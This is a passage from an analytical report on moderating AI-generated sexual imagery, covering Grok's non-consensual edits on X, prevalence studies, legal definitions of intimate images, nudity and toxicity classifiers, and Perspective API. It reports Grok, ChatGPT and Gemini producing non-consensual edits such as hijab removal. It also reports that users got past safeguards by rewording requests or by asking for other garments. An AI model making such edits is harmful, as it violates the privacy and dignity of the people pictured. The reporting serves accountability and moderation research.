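A drop that large is unlikely to be noise, but its cause is uncertain. X announced its clothing rule on the evening of the 14th, so the sample comes from that day or earlier. X may have introduced the measures before announcing them. The limit to paying subscribers had also been in force for several days and had changed who was making the requests. Public anger, and Musk's warning on 3 January that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences, may also have deterred some users.

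The study's measure, minimal attire, is almost the same feature that X's rule names. If the rule works, the share of such pictures falls whether users give up or ask for something sexual that the vision model doesn't class as minimal attire. The 10% figure is therefore good evidence that @Grok was making fewer bikini pictures, but weaker evidence about sexualised pictures in general.

Conger and colleagues observed that in the week after the announcement, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still made pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They don't give a number for either, so we don't know how many people used these alternatives.

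Grok's website and app continued to produce far more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. A nudity detector could easily have recognised this material. AI Forensics and *Wired* had reported on the explicit content on the website on 7 January, before X introduced either restriction, so its presence is not evidence that the restrictions drove people there.

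### What Grok still produced in February and March

Fontana and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what continued. X had refused their request for data under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so they set up ten accounts that loaded Grok's public replies page at random times each day, collecting about 20 recent conversations per visit. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they gathered just over 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041.

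A vision-language model compared the picture before and after the edit in each conversation. It flagged a conversation only if it classified the user as having explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok as having complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of the 2,643 flagged cases, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations. Without the 57 cases in which users claimed to be the person in the picture, the figure is 2.94%. The true rate may be a little higher, since the model will have missed some cases.

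Confirmed cases appeared throughout the five weeks, not just in a brief burst after some new trick had spread. Their share was in the low single digits on most days, above 4% on several, and slightly above 6% on one. All five weeks came after both of X's January restrictions, so each of these pictures either got past the restrictions or fell outside them.

This 3% is not directly comparable with the Center's 65%, so the difference does not show that the problem had shrunk by a factor of 20. The Center counted any photorealistic person in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request, a real person and a picture that matched the request. Many of the Center's 3 million images would not meet those criteria.

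Even so, the volume of abuse on X probably fell a great deal. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts tagging @Grok in late December asked for an image. In Fontana and colleagues' collection, only about 2.5% of conversations contained an image from Grok. The first figure counts requests and the second counts finished images, so refusals explain some of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

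Fontana and colleagues could not measure how often X's safeguards succeeded, because they analysed only conversations in which Grok had made a picture and so left out every request it refused. A prevalence of 3% is possible whether the safeguards stopped nine out of ten abusive requests or almost none.

The 1,526 cases came from only 839 users, about 4% of everyone who had asked for an image. Nine of those users accounted for 309 of the cases.

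### What the request types suggest about coverage

Fontana and colleagues used language models to derive categories of user requests from written summaries of the confirmed conversations, and then to score each conversation against every category. Three quarters of the conversations fell into two or more categories, so the shares add up to well over 100%.

| What the user asked for | Share of the 1,526 conversations |
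|---|---|
| More revealing clothing or more exposed skin | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Clothing removal or more nudity | 42.2% |
| A specific costume | 28.4% |
| Added effects, props or people | 25.5% |
| A different pose or angle | 20.2% |
| Swimwear | 5.2% |

Four further categories, each below 15%, covered other changes to garments, bodies and faces.

The third row matters most for a nudity filter. If the pictures matched the requests exactly, and every request in that row produced a nude picture, nudity would have a coverage of 0.42, the same as in the earlier invented example. Even a perfect nudity detector would then miss the other 58%, about 880 of these conversations. Fontana and colleagues conclude that moderation focused on explicit keywords or nudity is unlikely to catch the full range of abuse they found.

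Their data support that conclusion but don't include the number. The category "clothing removal or more nudity" covers any explicit request to expose more skin, including a request to undo a few buttons, which may produce a picture that a nudity detector wouldn't flag. Grok can also deliver more or less than the user wanted, so a request for a revealing outfit might produce nudity that the user never mentioned. Some of the original photographs may already have shown nudity. The models that assigned the categories worked from summaries of conversations and did not inspect the pictures for nudity.

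The shares also depend on how the models assigned the categories and on which users made the requests. When Fontana and colleagues tried a stricter scoring rule as a check, the 42.2% fell to about 37%. Nine users made a fifth of the requests, so their tastes could shift any row of the table by several percentage points.

Someone with access to the 1,526 output pictures could measure the coverage directly and fairly easily by labelling each one as nude or not. The share of nude pictures would be the coverage, at least for public pictures from @Grok in those weeks. Until then, 0.42 is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

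### What they suggest about a swimwear rule

The rule's only named example is the bikini, but roughly 79 of the 1,526 conversations (5.2%) involved a request for swimwear. A rule that stopped only those conversations would have missed about 95% of the abuse.

But these conversations took place after X introduced the rule, and they include only successful requests. If the rule worked well against bikinis, few of them would involve bikinis, regardless of what people had wanted in December.

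Suppose, for illustration, that users made 1,000 sexualised edits a day before the rule, 500 of them involving bikinis. If the rule stops 95% of the bikini edits and nobody changes their behaviour, 25 bikini edits and 500 others remain. The abuse has nearly halved, and swimwear makes up 4.8% of what is left, close to the 5.2% that Fontana and colleagues found. Their figure describes the abuse that remained in February and March, so we can't use it to work out how much of the original abuse a swimwear rule would have covered.

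The kind of failure also depends on how one reads X's phrase "revealing clothing such as bikinis". A broad reading would include most of the outfits in the table, which means X had already promised to prevent much of what Fontana and colleagues found but failed to detect it. If the rule means bikinis and little else, most of the cases fell outside it and the definition was at fault. The leotards and one-piece swimsuits that Conger and colleagues saw suggest that X was enforcing something close to the narrow reading. Even then, the 79 or so swimwear cases mean that X did not enforce it consistently.

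### Did the abuse move to forms X had not blocked?

Users denied bikinis may have turned to costumes and poses instead. Such displacement would mean that the rule had changed the look of the abuse more than its amount. The three studies can't be used to test for this, because none has counts of the same categories from before and after the restriction.

| Study | Dates | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
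| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Photorealistic person in a sexual situation or revealing clothing, including swimwear | 65% of images |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Person in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Person in minimal attire | Below 10% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Explicit request to sexualise a real person, and a picture that complied | 2.94–3.05% of image conversations |

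AI Forensics came closest to a before-and-after comparison, since it used one category in both of its samples. But its second sample ended on the day X announced the rule, and it didn't count sexualised pictures of people in more clothing, which is where displaced abuse would appear. Fontana and colleagues counted those pictures but have no data from before the rule, and they say they can't determine whether NSII had increased, decreased or stayed the same.

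In the invented example, displacement would show up in the 500 edits that didn't involve bikinis. If 200 of the 475 blocked edits came back in another form, that number would rise to 700. The swimwear share would be only slightly lower, at 3.4% instead of 4.8%, so it would be hard to tell from a table of shares after the rule whether displacement had occurred. Comparing the number of other edits before and after the rule could easily show this, provided that nothing else had changed. On X, much else had changed within the same week, including who was allowed to make pictures.

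Some evidence suggests that individual users adapted. Fontana and colleagues cite Lefkowitz's audit of 43 incidents on X, which identified substitute terms people used to get past safeguards. This shows that people reworded their requests, but not that they turned to other kinds of picture, because a new word can request the same bikini image. People may also have moved to Grok's website or app, where requests are private and none of these studies could have tracked them.

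There is strong evidence that sexualised edits persisted on X after the restriction, but only weak evidence that users switched from blocked forms to these. If users did switch, blocking another garment will mostly lead them to request a different one. Otherwise, each addition to the list permanently removes some abuse, and the costumes and poses in the table are forms the rule never covered.

### What X and xAI say

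X said in January that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. The companies did not respond when Conger and colleagues asked for comment on the counts.

In June, *Wired* found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and of one American politician, still accessible on Grok's website despite the restrictions, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that one Grok video shared on X showed Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, dancing in a bikini. St. Clair had sued xAI in January over earlier deepfakes.

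By November SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, owned xAI, and Oregon and Virginia sued it over the images. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, quotes X's reply. X said that people who used Grok Imagine, Grok's image and video generator, to make sexual material involving minors had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to circumvent its safeguards. It said it had promptly tightened those safeguards, which it described as designed to refuse requests for "explicit images of minors or real people". In July xAI had sued a user it accused of making such material.

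Plain requests worked on @Grok in December, so X's account of circumvention doesn't fit what happened there. It may be accurate for the cases X had in mind, since the statement is about Grok Imagine and sexual material involving minors. The word "explicit" matters more here, because safeguards could refuse every request for an explicit image of a real person and still allow the costume picture and many of the edits that Fontana and colleagues recorded. X could then truthfully say that its protections worked as designed.

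### Where the investigations stand

Nearly a year after the episode, the main European investigations are still open. The European Commission opened one in January under the Digital Services Act. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, including the spread of manipulated sexually explicit images, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

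The Act requires large platforms to assess such risks themselves. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reviewed X's three annual reports and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. They treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks and minors' access to the platform, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. Checking a viewer's age gives no information about who appears in a picture.

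In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom concluded in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction and announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok on X from accounts and devices it managed. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had not issued provisional findings by then and planned another update before the end of the year. The audit took place in February and March, the months that Fontana and colleagues studied, so its results would be a useful comparison, but Ofcom's October update doesn't include them.

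The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened its investigation on 15 January 2026 and published its findings on 11 June. It found that X and xAI had broken privacy law and that the safeguards then in place were insufficient. It recommended that X suspend Grok until it had better safeguards. The companies disputed the findings and said they had already removed illegal content and limited what users could do, JURIST reported in *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026). xAI accepted some of the recommendations, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. The commissioner cannot fine the companies or order them to comply.

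California's attorney general opened an investigation in January. Chen (2026) reports in *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* that the Oregon and Virginia lawsuits rely on consumer protection law. Both states allege that the company misled the public about how safe its products were, so a court may have to compare what X promised with what its safeguards did.

The British and EU cases concern X and the version of Grok built into it. AI Forensics pointed out in January that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's own website and app, where the most explicit pictures were. The EU's AI Act may now cover them. At the start of December 2026 it began to apply to AI systems that generate non-consensual "sexually explicit and intimate content", according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Whether that includes the costume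 picture depends on what counts as intimate.

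## Consent, religious dress, art and law: what a nudity score leaves out

A woman takes a nude self-portrait and sends it to her partner. After they separate, he posts it online to humiliate her. The file is the same both times, so a detector that analyzes only the image has to give it the same score, even though sharing it was her choice the first time and abuse the second.

Consent applies to particular acts rather than to pictures. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a crime in the US to publish intimate pictures of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Under the Act, agreeing to the creation of a picture or sending it to someone does not establish consent to its publication. So even proof that the woman took the picture herself would not show that her former partner was allowed to post it.

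Whether a person is identifiable also depends on who sees the picture. The Act protects anyone whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature appears, and gives a unique birthmark as an example. A birthmark identifies a woman only to people who know she has it, so her family may recognise her in a picture that looks anonymous to a moderator.

Whether taking an intimate photograph is a crime, and how serious a crime, can also depend on why it was taken. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates offences of taking such a photograph without the person's consent, though these did not come into force immediately. The basic offence is minor, but the penalty rises to as much as two years in prison if the photographer meant to humiliate the person or took the picture for sexual gratification. A health professional who photographs a patient unable to consent, as part of the patient's care,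 does not commit the basic offence.

An image generator has some information beyond the picture, such as the user's request and the account it came from. A service could also ask for proof of consent before editing a photograph of someone.

### What four chatbots refused to remove

A person can also object to an edit that exposes nothing a nudity detector looks for. On 1 October 2026 the *Guardian* published a test by its reporter Johana Bhuiyan of whether chatbots would make such an edit. According to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), Bhuiyan gave four chatbots a picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did so. Google's Gemini refused, citing the lack of consent, but produced a picture of the woman with her hair uncovered after Bhuiyan reworded the request. Anthropic's Claude, which can't edit images, said it would not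 make this edit even if it could.

ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit. Gemini removed the habit and, after another rewording, the turban.

ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT's reason was that taking off a hijab changes a head covering, while taking off a dress would expose the body. Grok called the hijab edit a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". Instead of removing the dress, it offered a "less explicit version", which could mean putting the woman in underwear.

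A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of how its safeguards work, because the model may be producing a plausible reason afterwards. But the explanations here fit the results, since both chatbots changed the head covering and protected the clothes over the body parts that a nudity detector checks for.

Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the cause. Later in the same exchange, after it had made the edit, ChatGPT acknowledged when asked that exposing the hair of someone who wears a hijab can seriously violate her privacy or religious practice. Gemini mentioned consent when it first refused, but the reworded request contained no new information about whether anyone had consented, so the refusal apparently depended on Bhuiyan's phrasing.

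The test was small, and chatbots can give different answers to the same request. The portraits were AI-generated, so the edits harmed nobody. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) points out that the results don't prove every chatbot would do the same to a photograph of a real woman. The four companies declined to comment.

Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the National Rally, prompted the test by sharing a photograph of a Muslim woman crossing a street, altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. Tech Times UK reports that nobody has established which software made the picture or whether Odoul edited it himself.

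In Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a similar test of more tools. The researcher uploaded photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with invented hair, and the other three gave inconsistent results, sometimes with a distorted or partial head covering. People usually upload their own photographs to a headshot service. A woman who does so has agreed to a more flattering portrait, but probably not to one without her hijab.

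A rule against ever removing head coverings would not solve the problem, because it would also block legitimate edits that can look exactly like harmful ones. Some women who wear a hijab may want to see themselves without it, and a film's costume designer may need to try different headwear on a photograph of an actor.

### Art that classifiers took for pornography

Filters make the opposite error with art when they flag pictures that contain nudity but have no victim. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three classifiers on 143 contemporary works with nudity that social media platforms had censored between 2016 and 2023, a larger set of nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and pornographic pictures from Reddit. Don't Delete Art, a campaign against online censorship of artists, provided the censored works. The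 classifiers were NudeNet's classifier, OpenNSFW2 (a successor to a Yahoo classifier), and the dating company Bumble's Private Detector. The table shows the share of each set that they flagged as unsafe.

| Pictures | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 censored artworks | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| 3,173 nudes from WikiArt | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| 3,043 pornographic pictures | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

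Private Detector raised the fewest false alarms on art, but it missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive towards nudity in general, rather than better at telling art from pornography.

The rates for the censored works are probably higher than a typical artist would face, because the set contains only pictures that a platform had already removed. WikiArt is a better guide to art in general, although many of its nudes are old paintings. The three classifiers disagreed on 83 of the censored works, while all three flagged five and all three passed 55.

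Two of the classifiers flagged nudes of women more often than nudes of men on WikiArt. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the nudes of women and 5.5% of the nudes of men, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 showed almost no difference.

The researchers also found signs of a bias by style. All three classifiers flagged the same 81 WikiArt pictures, and 11 of those were by Zinaida Serebriakova, about a fifth of her 53 works in the collection. Only three were by Amedeo Modigliani, who had 54 works in it. But painters also differ in what they paint, so the classifiers may have been reacting to poses and subjects as well as style.

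Riccio and colleagues then tried to improve the classifiers by training them further on WikiArt nudes labelled safe and pornography labelled unsafe. Afterwards all three correctly classified more than 95% of new pictures from those two sources, but only about 60% of the censored works. Private Detector's accuracy on the censored works fell from 78.5% to 57.9%. One possible reason is that the training taught the classifiers to tell paintings from photographs, and two thirds of the censored works were photographs or photorealistic drawings.

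The researchers suggest that visual information may not be enough to separate art from pornography, but their next experiment complicates that conclusion. They used CLIP to compare each picture with five phrases for artistic nudity and five for pornography, which correctly passed 84.7% of the censored works. Although they describe this method as combining images with text, the phrases were the same for every picture, so CLIP had no extra information about who made a work or why. Its better result means that the pictures contained useful information that the other classifiers had not used.

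The method caught 82.8% of the pornography, while NudeNet caught 95.8%. The pictures it missed mostly showed women in refined poses and lighting. A non-consensual picture in the same style might also be mistaken for art.

The study counts every artwork as safe, partly because it assumes that artistic nudity involves consent. That assumption is reasonable for works submitted by the artists themselves, but it concerns how people made the pictures, which none of the classifiers could check.

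### What three laws count as intimate

Legislators have had to write similar distinctions into legal definitions. To compare these definitions, imagine that someone edits an ordinary photograph of a real woman in a hijab and a long dress, then posts four realistic versions without her consent. She is nude in the first, in underwear in the second and in swimwear in the third. In the fourth, she still wears the dress but her hair is uncovered. Her pose is neutral in all four.

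The TAKE IT DOWN Act takes its definition of an intimate picture from a 2022 federal law that allows victims to sue. That law lists uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus and female nipples, along with sexual fluids and sexually explicit conduct. The nude edit meets this definition, and the other three normally would not.

English law goes further. Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, as amended, a picture is intimate if it shows someone's genitals, buttocks or breasts bare, covered only by underwear or visible through transparent clothing, or if it shows the person doing something that a reasonable person would consider sexual. The Act exempts the kind of thing people ordinarily see in public, except breastfeeding. The underwear edit is therefore intimate, but the swimwear edit would usually be exempt. If the editor also gave the woman in swimwear a sexual pose that people don't ordinarily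 see in public, the picture could be intimate. The same reasoning might apply to the costume picture from the first section.

The EU's December rule, the newest of the three, concerns non-consensual "sexually explicit and intimate content", in the European Commission's wording. A nude edit would presumably count. On that wording alone, whether the underwear and swimwear edits count depends on how regulators and courts interpret "intimate".

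| Edit | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Sexual Offences Act 2003 | EU rule, on the Commission's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | Intimate | Intimate | Very likely covered |
| Underwear | Normally not intimate | Intimate | Depends on "intimate" |
| Swimwear | Normally not intimate | Usually not, unless the pose or act is sexual | Depends on "intimate" |
| Hair uncovered | Not intimate | Not intimate | Probably not covered |

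The American and English laws clearly differ only in the underwear row. Underwear is also the alternative Grok offered when it refused to remove the dress. Sharing that "less explicit version" of a real woman's photograph without her consent could be a crime in England.

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, American prosecutors must prove more than that a fake picture of an adult meets the definition. They must also prove that the publisher intended harm or caused it, and that a reasonable person could not tell the picture from a real one. The person pictured must not have voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and the picture must not concern a matter of public interest. Making the picture is not an offence under the Act unless somebody publishes it. In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't define "publish", so a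 court might decide that sending a picture to one other person doesn't count.

Since May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The request must be signed and include a short statement that the picture is not consensual. This gives the platform information about consent that no classifier can supply. The Congressional Research Service sees some doubt about whether the duty covers AI-made pictures, because the removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions" while the criminal section deals separately with "digital forgeries". But the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which suggests that the duty does cover them.

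### Where a filter built on the legal text would fall short

Suppose a developer wants to block exactly what the American law prohibits. When the generator finishes a picture, nobody has published it or knows whether it will cause harm, so the filter can check only for the listed body parts and, perhaps, for realism and a recognisable person. The developer would end up with something close to a nudity detector.

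Such a filter would allow three of the four edits. It could also allow nude edits that look obviously fake, because the Act covers only forgeries that a reasonable person can't distinguish from real pictures. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that realism is the right test. Face-swapping programs in the 2010s made less convincing pictures than today's models, but researchers, activists and journalists documented that the pictures were still extremely harmful to the people in them.

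Ding and colleagues draw on research on victims to list psychological, physical, financial and reputational harms. Women also withdraw from online spaces because they fear harassment, and some schools in Australia and South Korea have let students remove their yearbook photographs. None of these harms requires a particular body part to be visible. The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, counted 55 apps in Google's store that can show women fully or partly naked, or in a bikini or other minimal clothing. Its definition therefore includes pictures that the American law leaves out.

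A filter built on English law would do better on underwear, but it would have to distinguish underwear from bikinis, which the law treats differently because people ordinarily wear bikinis in public. The two can cover exactly the same skin, so a nudity detector gives them similar scores, and no threshold on those scores can reproduce the legal distinction. A classifier trained to recognise underwear would have trouble with garments that could be either.

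The public-view exception also explains why the law offers so little to the woman whose hair is uncovered by an edit. People often see uncovered hair in public, even though she keeps hers covered. The harm comes from the edit showing what she chose not to show. The American Act has a condition about whether the person voluntarily exposed what the picture depicts, but a court would reach it only if the picture already showed one of the listed body parts or sexual acts.

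Part of the mismatch comes from whom the laws target. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on AI-made intimate images and found that only five explicitly target technology companies or tools, while the vast majority target individuals who make, request or share the images. A court judging an individual can hear witnesses and consider the evidence for months, which is impossible for a filter that must run in seconds. Newer rules shift the duty towards the tools. In May 2026, for instance, Minnesota passed a law that forbids owners of websites and apps to let people use them to "nudify" pictures.

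### The case for a narrow line

A filter limited to visible nudity still has considerable advantages. Users can predict what it will block, and developers can test it against a written list. Testing for "degrading" or "sexualised" content is much harder because careful people disagree about what counts, as Fontana and colleagues' annotators did. A broad rule against such content could also stop a swimwear shop from editing its own catalogue. Legal drafters have a similar reason to be precise. The Congressional Research Service mentions the rule of lenity, under which American courts may resolve an ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

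Broad definitions also matter more when a platform has a reason to remove too much. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform that ignores a valid request risks enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, but it is protected from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith because the picture appeared to be unlawful. Removal is therefore usually the safer choice. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious and gendered harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's definition is narrow, and one that included "degrading" pictures would attract more criticism.

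Some evidence on accuracy comes from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) sampled about 111 posts for each of nine labels. The researchers agreed that all the sampled posts labelled "porn" were unsafe, as were 85.6% of those labelled "sexual", which Bluesky reserves for content without nudity, and 50.9% of those labelled "rude". Bluesky took a median of 5.5 seconds to apply a "porn" label and 8.4 days to apply a "rude" one.

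The comparison with "rude" exaggerates the advantage of a narrow criterion. Nearly all of the "rude" posts were replies, and the researchers read them without the surrounding conversations, so some of the disagreement may reflect missing context rather than a vague label. The comparison with "sexual" is fairer. Going beyond nudity meant that about one label in seven was wrong, but it took almost no extra time, as the median was 6.2 seconds. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on what the label does. By default, Bluesky hides posts labelled "porn" but only puts a warning on those labelled "sexual", so a mistaken "sexual" label does less damage than a mistaken block.

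Nudity is also less clear-cut than it seems. The three classifiers in Riccio and colleagues' study agreed on only 60 of the 143 censored artworks, and the thresholds used with NudeNet differ between papers. People can also learn from a clear rule what they can still make. For example, Grok produced images of leotards after X had restricted bikinis.

A rule can cover more than nudity and still be clear. The underwear clause in English law is about as specific as a list of body parts. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence of sharing a photograph of a person that has semen on it, or an edited image that appears to show this. The person in the photograph may be fully dressed, so a nudity detector could easily score it as an ordinary portrait. Laws can expand this way, one precisely described form of abuse at a time, but each addition usually comes after people have already suffered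 that abuse.

Bluesky's filtering rules are narrower than its detector. Hive's commercial classifier scores each picture on about a hundred features, but Bluesky's published rules use only some of them. Singh and colleagues searched for unlabelled posts resembling ones that Bluesky had labelled, and found 36 that they judged unsafe and that the published rules also missed. In 22 of these, a feature the rules use scored just below its threshold. In the other 14, Hive gave the picture a high score for suggestive content, but no rule used that score. Bluesky could add a rule that uses this score without training a new detector, but it would have to decide how many harmless beach photographs it was willing to label.

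## Toxicity scores for text and the harms they stand in for

Websites that moderate written comments use scores too. The best-known scores come from Perspective API, a free service run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw launched the service in 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, including some from the *New York Times*.

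Researchers also came to depend on Perspective. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues found 223 papers that applied it. Researchers tested it as a detector of abuse in 83 of them, used it to study online discussion in 50, and used it to filter training text for language models or grade the models' output in the other 90. Many of these researchers wanted to measure something other than toxicity, such as hate speech or political incivility.

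### Short texts and inconsistent labels

Perspective scores a sentence or short text without any other information, such as who wrote it, whom it addresses or what it replies to, so an insult between friends gets the same score as an identical insult from a stranger. It also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits, so a long comment that turns abusive near the end can score low.

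Jigsaw trained the model on millions of comments that people had labelled. According to *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* (2023), each comment's label was the fraction of raters who called it toxic.

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and also likely to make people leave the discussion. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for annotators joined these two conditions with "or", so a comment needed to meet only one of them to count as toxic.

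A rude joke that keeps everyone in the thread reading isn't toxic under the public definition, but an annotator who followed the instructions would label it toxic. The model learned from the labels, so a website operator who reads only the definition will expect a narrower filter than the one they get.

The second condition is also hard to apply, because annotators must predict what other people will do. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Toxic comments may drive some readers away and hold others' attention, and one label per comment can't record both effects.

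### What a score of 0.8 means

*Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) follows Perspective's documentation in interpreting a score of 0.8 to mean that eight in ten people would find the comment toxic. This interpretation seems natural given how Jigsaw made the labels, but Jigsaw also adjusted the scores using a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, which is true of few real comment sections.

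To see how much this matters, suppose that a score s is exactly the probability that a comment is toxic when half of all comments are. On a site where only a share p of comments are toxic, and the comments are otherwise similar, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a comment with that score is toxic:

odds = s / (1 − s) × p / (1 − p)

If s is 0.8 and p is 0.05, the odds are 4 × 0.053, or about 0.21, which is a probability of 17%. A moderator who deleted every comment with that score would be wrong about five times in six.

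Users also choose their own thresholds, although Jigsaw gives some guidance, such as how to interpret a score of 0.7 compared with 0.9. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which analysed about 20 million posts in Hindi, counted anything above 0.2 as toxic. The study checked this low threshold against the judgements of students who read Hindi. Studies of language models have used much higher thresholds, such as 0.7.

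Even a carefully chosen threshold can stop working, because Jigsaw retrained its toxicity model without letting users keep an earlier version. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, reducing the number that counted as toxic by 49%.

### Toxicity as a measure of political incivility

*Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) used Detoxify, an openly available toxicity classifier, to find uncivil posts by American legislators. The paper called it "reasonable to assume" that such a classifier can identify the markers of political incivility.

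In 2025, Gervais, Dye and Chin tested that assumption for Perspective by comparing its scores for congressional tweets with human coders' judgements of incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. A detector would have that F1 if, for example, a third of its flags were correct and it missed two thirds of the uncivil tweets.

Part of the reason may be that incivility was fairly rare, which makes a high F1 harder for any detector to reach. A threshold of zero flags every tweet and gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of tweets that are uncivil. If no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33, p was at most about 0.2.

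The results for television were also weak. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings of news programmes. The correlation was 0.51 for short segments and 0.29 for whole transcripts. Perspective's scores were higher for the most uncivil segments but didn't distinguish between milder ones.

A weak proxy can still be useful for some comparisons. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) measured incivility with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, and repeated the analysis with Perspective's scores for 234 parties in 26 countries. Both methods found the same differences between parties, but their results differed on changes over time and differences between countries. The study attributes this to known faults in Perspective, such as scoring text in less common languages too low. That explanation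 is plausible, but it assumes that GPT-4.1 is more accurate.

### Insults and identities across languages

Perspective's scores for other languages can also be too high. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than text in other languages, which makes international comparisons risky.

Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) give examples of both kinds of error in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*. A short English sentence containing an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same sentence with the English equivalent scored 0.97. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, but "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17.

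The researchers chose these pairs as illustrations, so they don't show how common such errors are. For the main study, the researchers instead searched 73 million tweets from seven countries where many people tweet in English, looking for words that were unusually common in one country's high-scoring tweets. They then substituted each word for "person" in 33 simple sentences and grouped the words by how they changed the scores. Finally, they asked people in each country how offensive the words were.

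In India, one group of words, including "muslim" and "feminist", raised the toxicity scores of many sentences, but Indian raters found these words no more offensive than a group that hardly affected the scores. Raters in Nigeria did find the equivalent group more offensive, so outsiders can't always tell which of a model's associations are mistakes.

### How HateCheck isolates a weakness

Developers usually test a classifier on examples they held back from its training data. If the training data contains few examples of a certain kind of text, such as people quoting abuse to condemn it, so will the held-back examples, and the classifier's mistakes on that kind of text will barely affect its average score.

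For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, reviewed earlier research, and wrote 29 tests. Eighteen each cover one way of expressing hate, such as a threat or a slur. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" differs from a hateful sentence by one word, so a model that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will get one of the two wrong.

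Five annotators checked each sentence. The researchers dropped any sentence if fewer than four annotators agreed with its intended label, along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728. In December 2020 they ran these through Perspective and used its identity-attack score, which fits hate speech better than the general toxicity score. They counted sentences scoring above 0.5 as hateful.

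| Type of sentence | Correct answer | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | Hateful | 100% |
| Implicit derogation of a named group | Hateful | 85.0% |
| Slur used as abuse | Hateful | 66.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | Not hateful | 28.4% |
| Harmless swearing | Not hateful | 98.0% |
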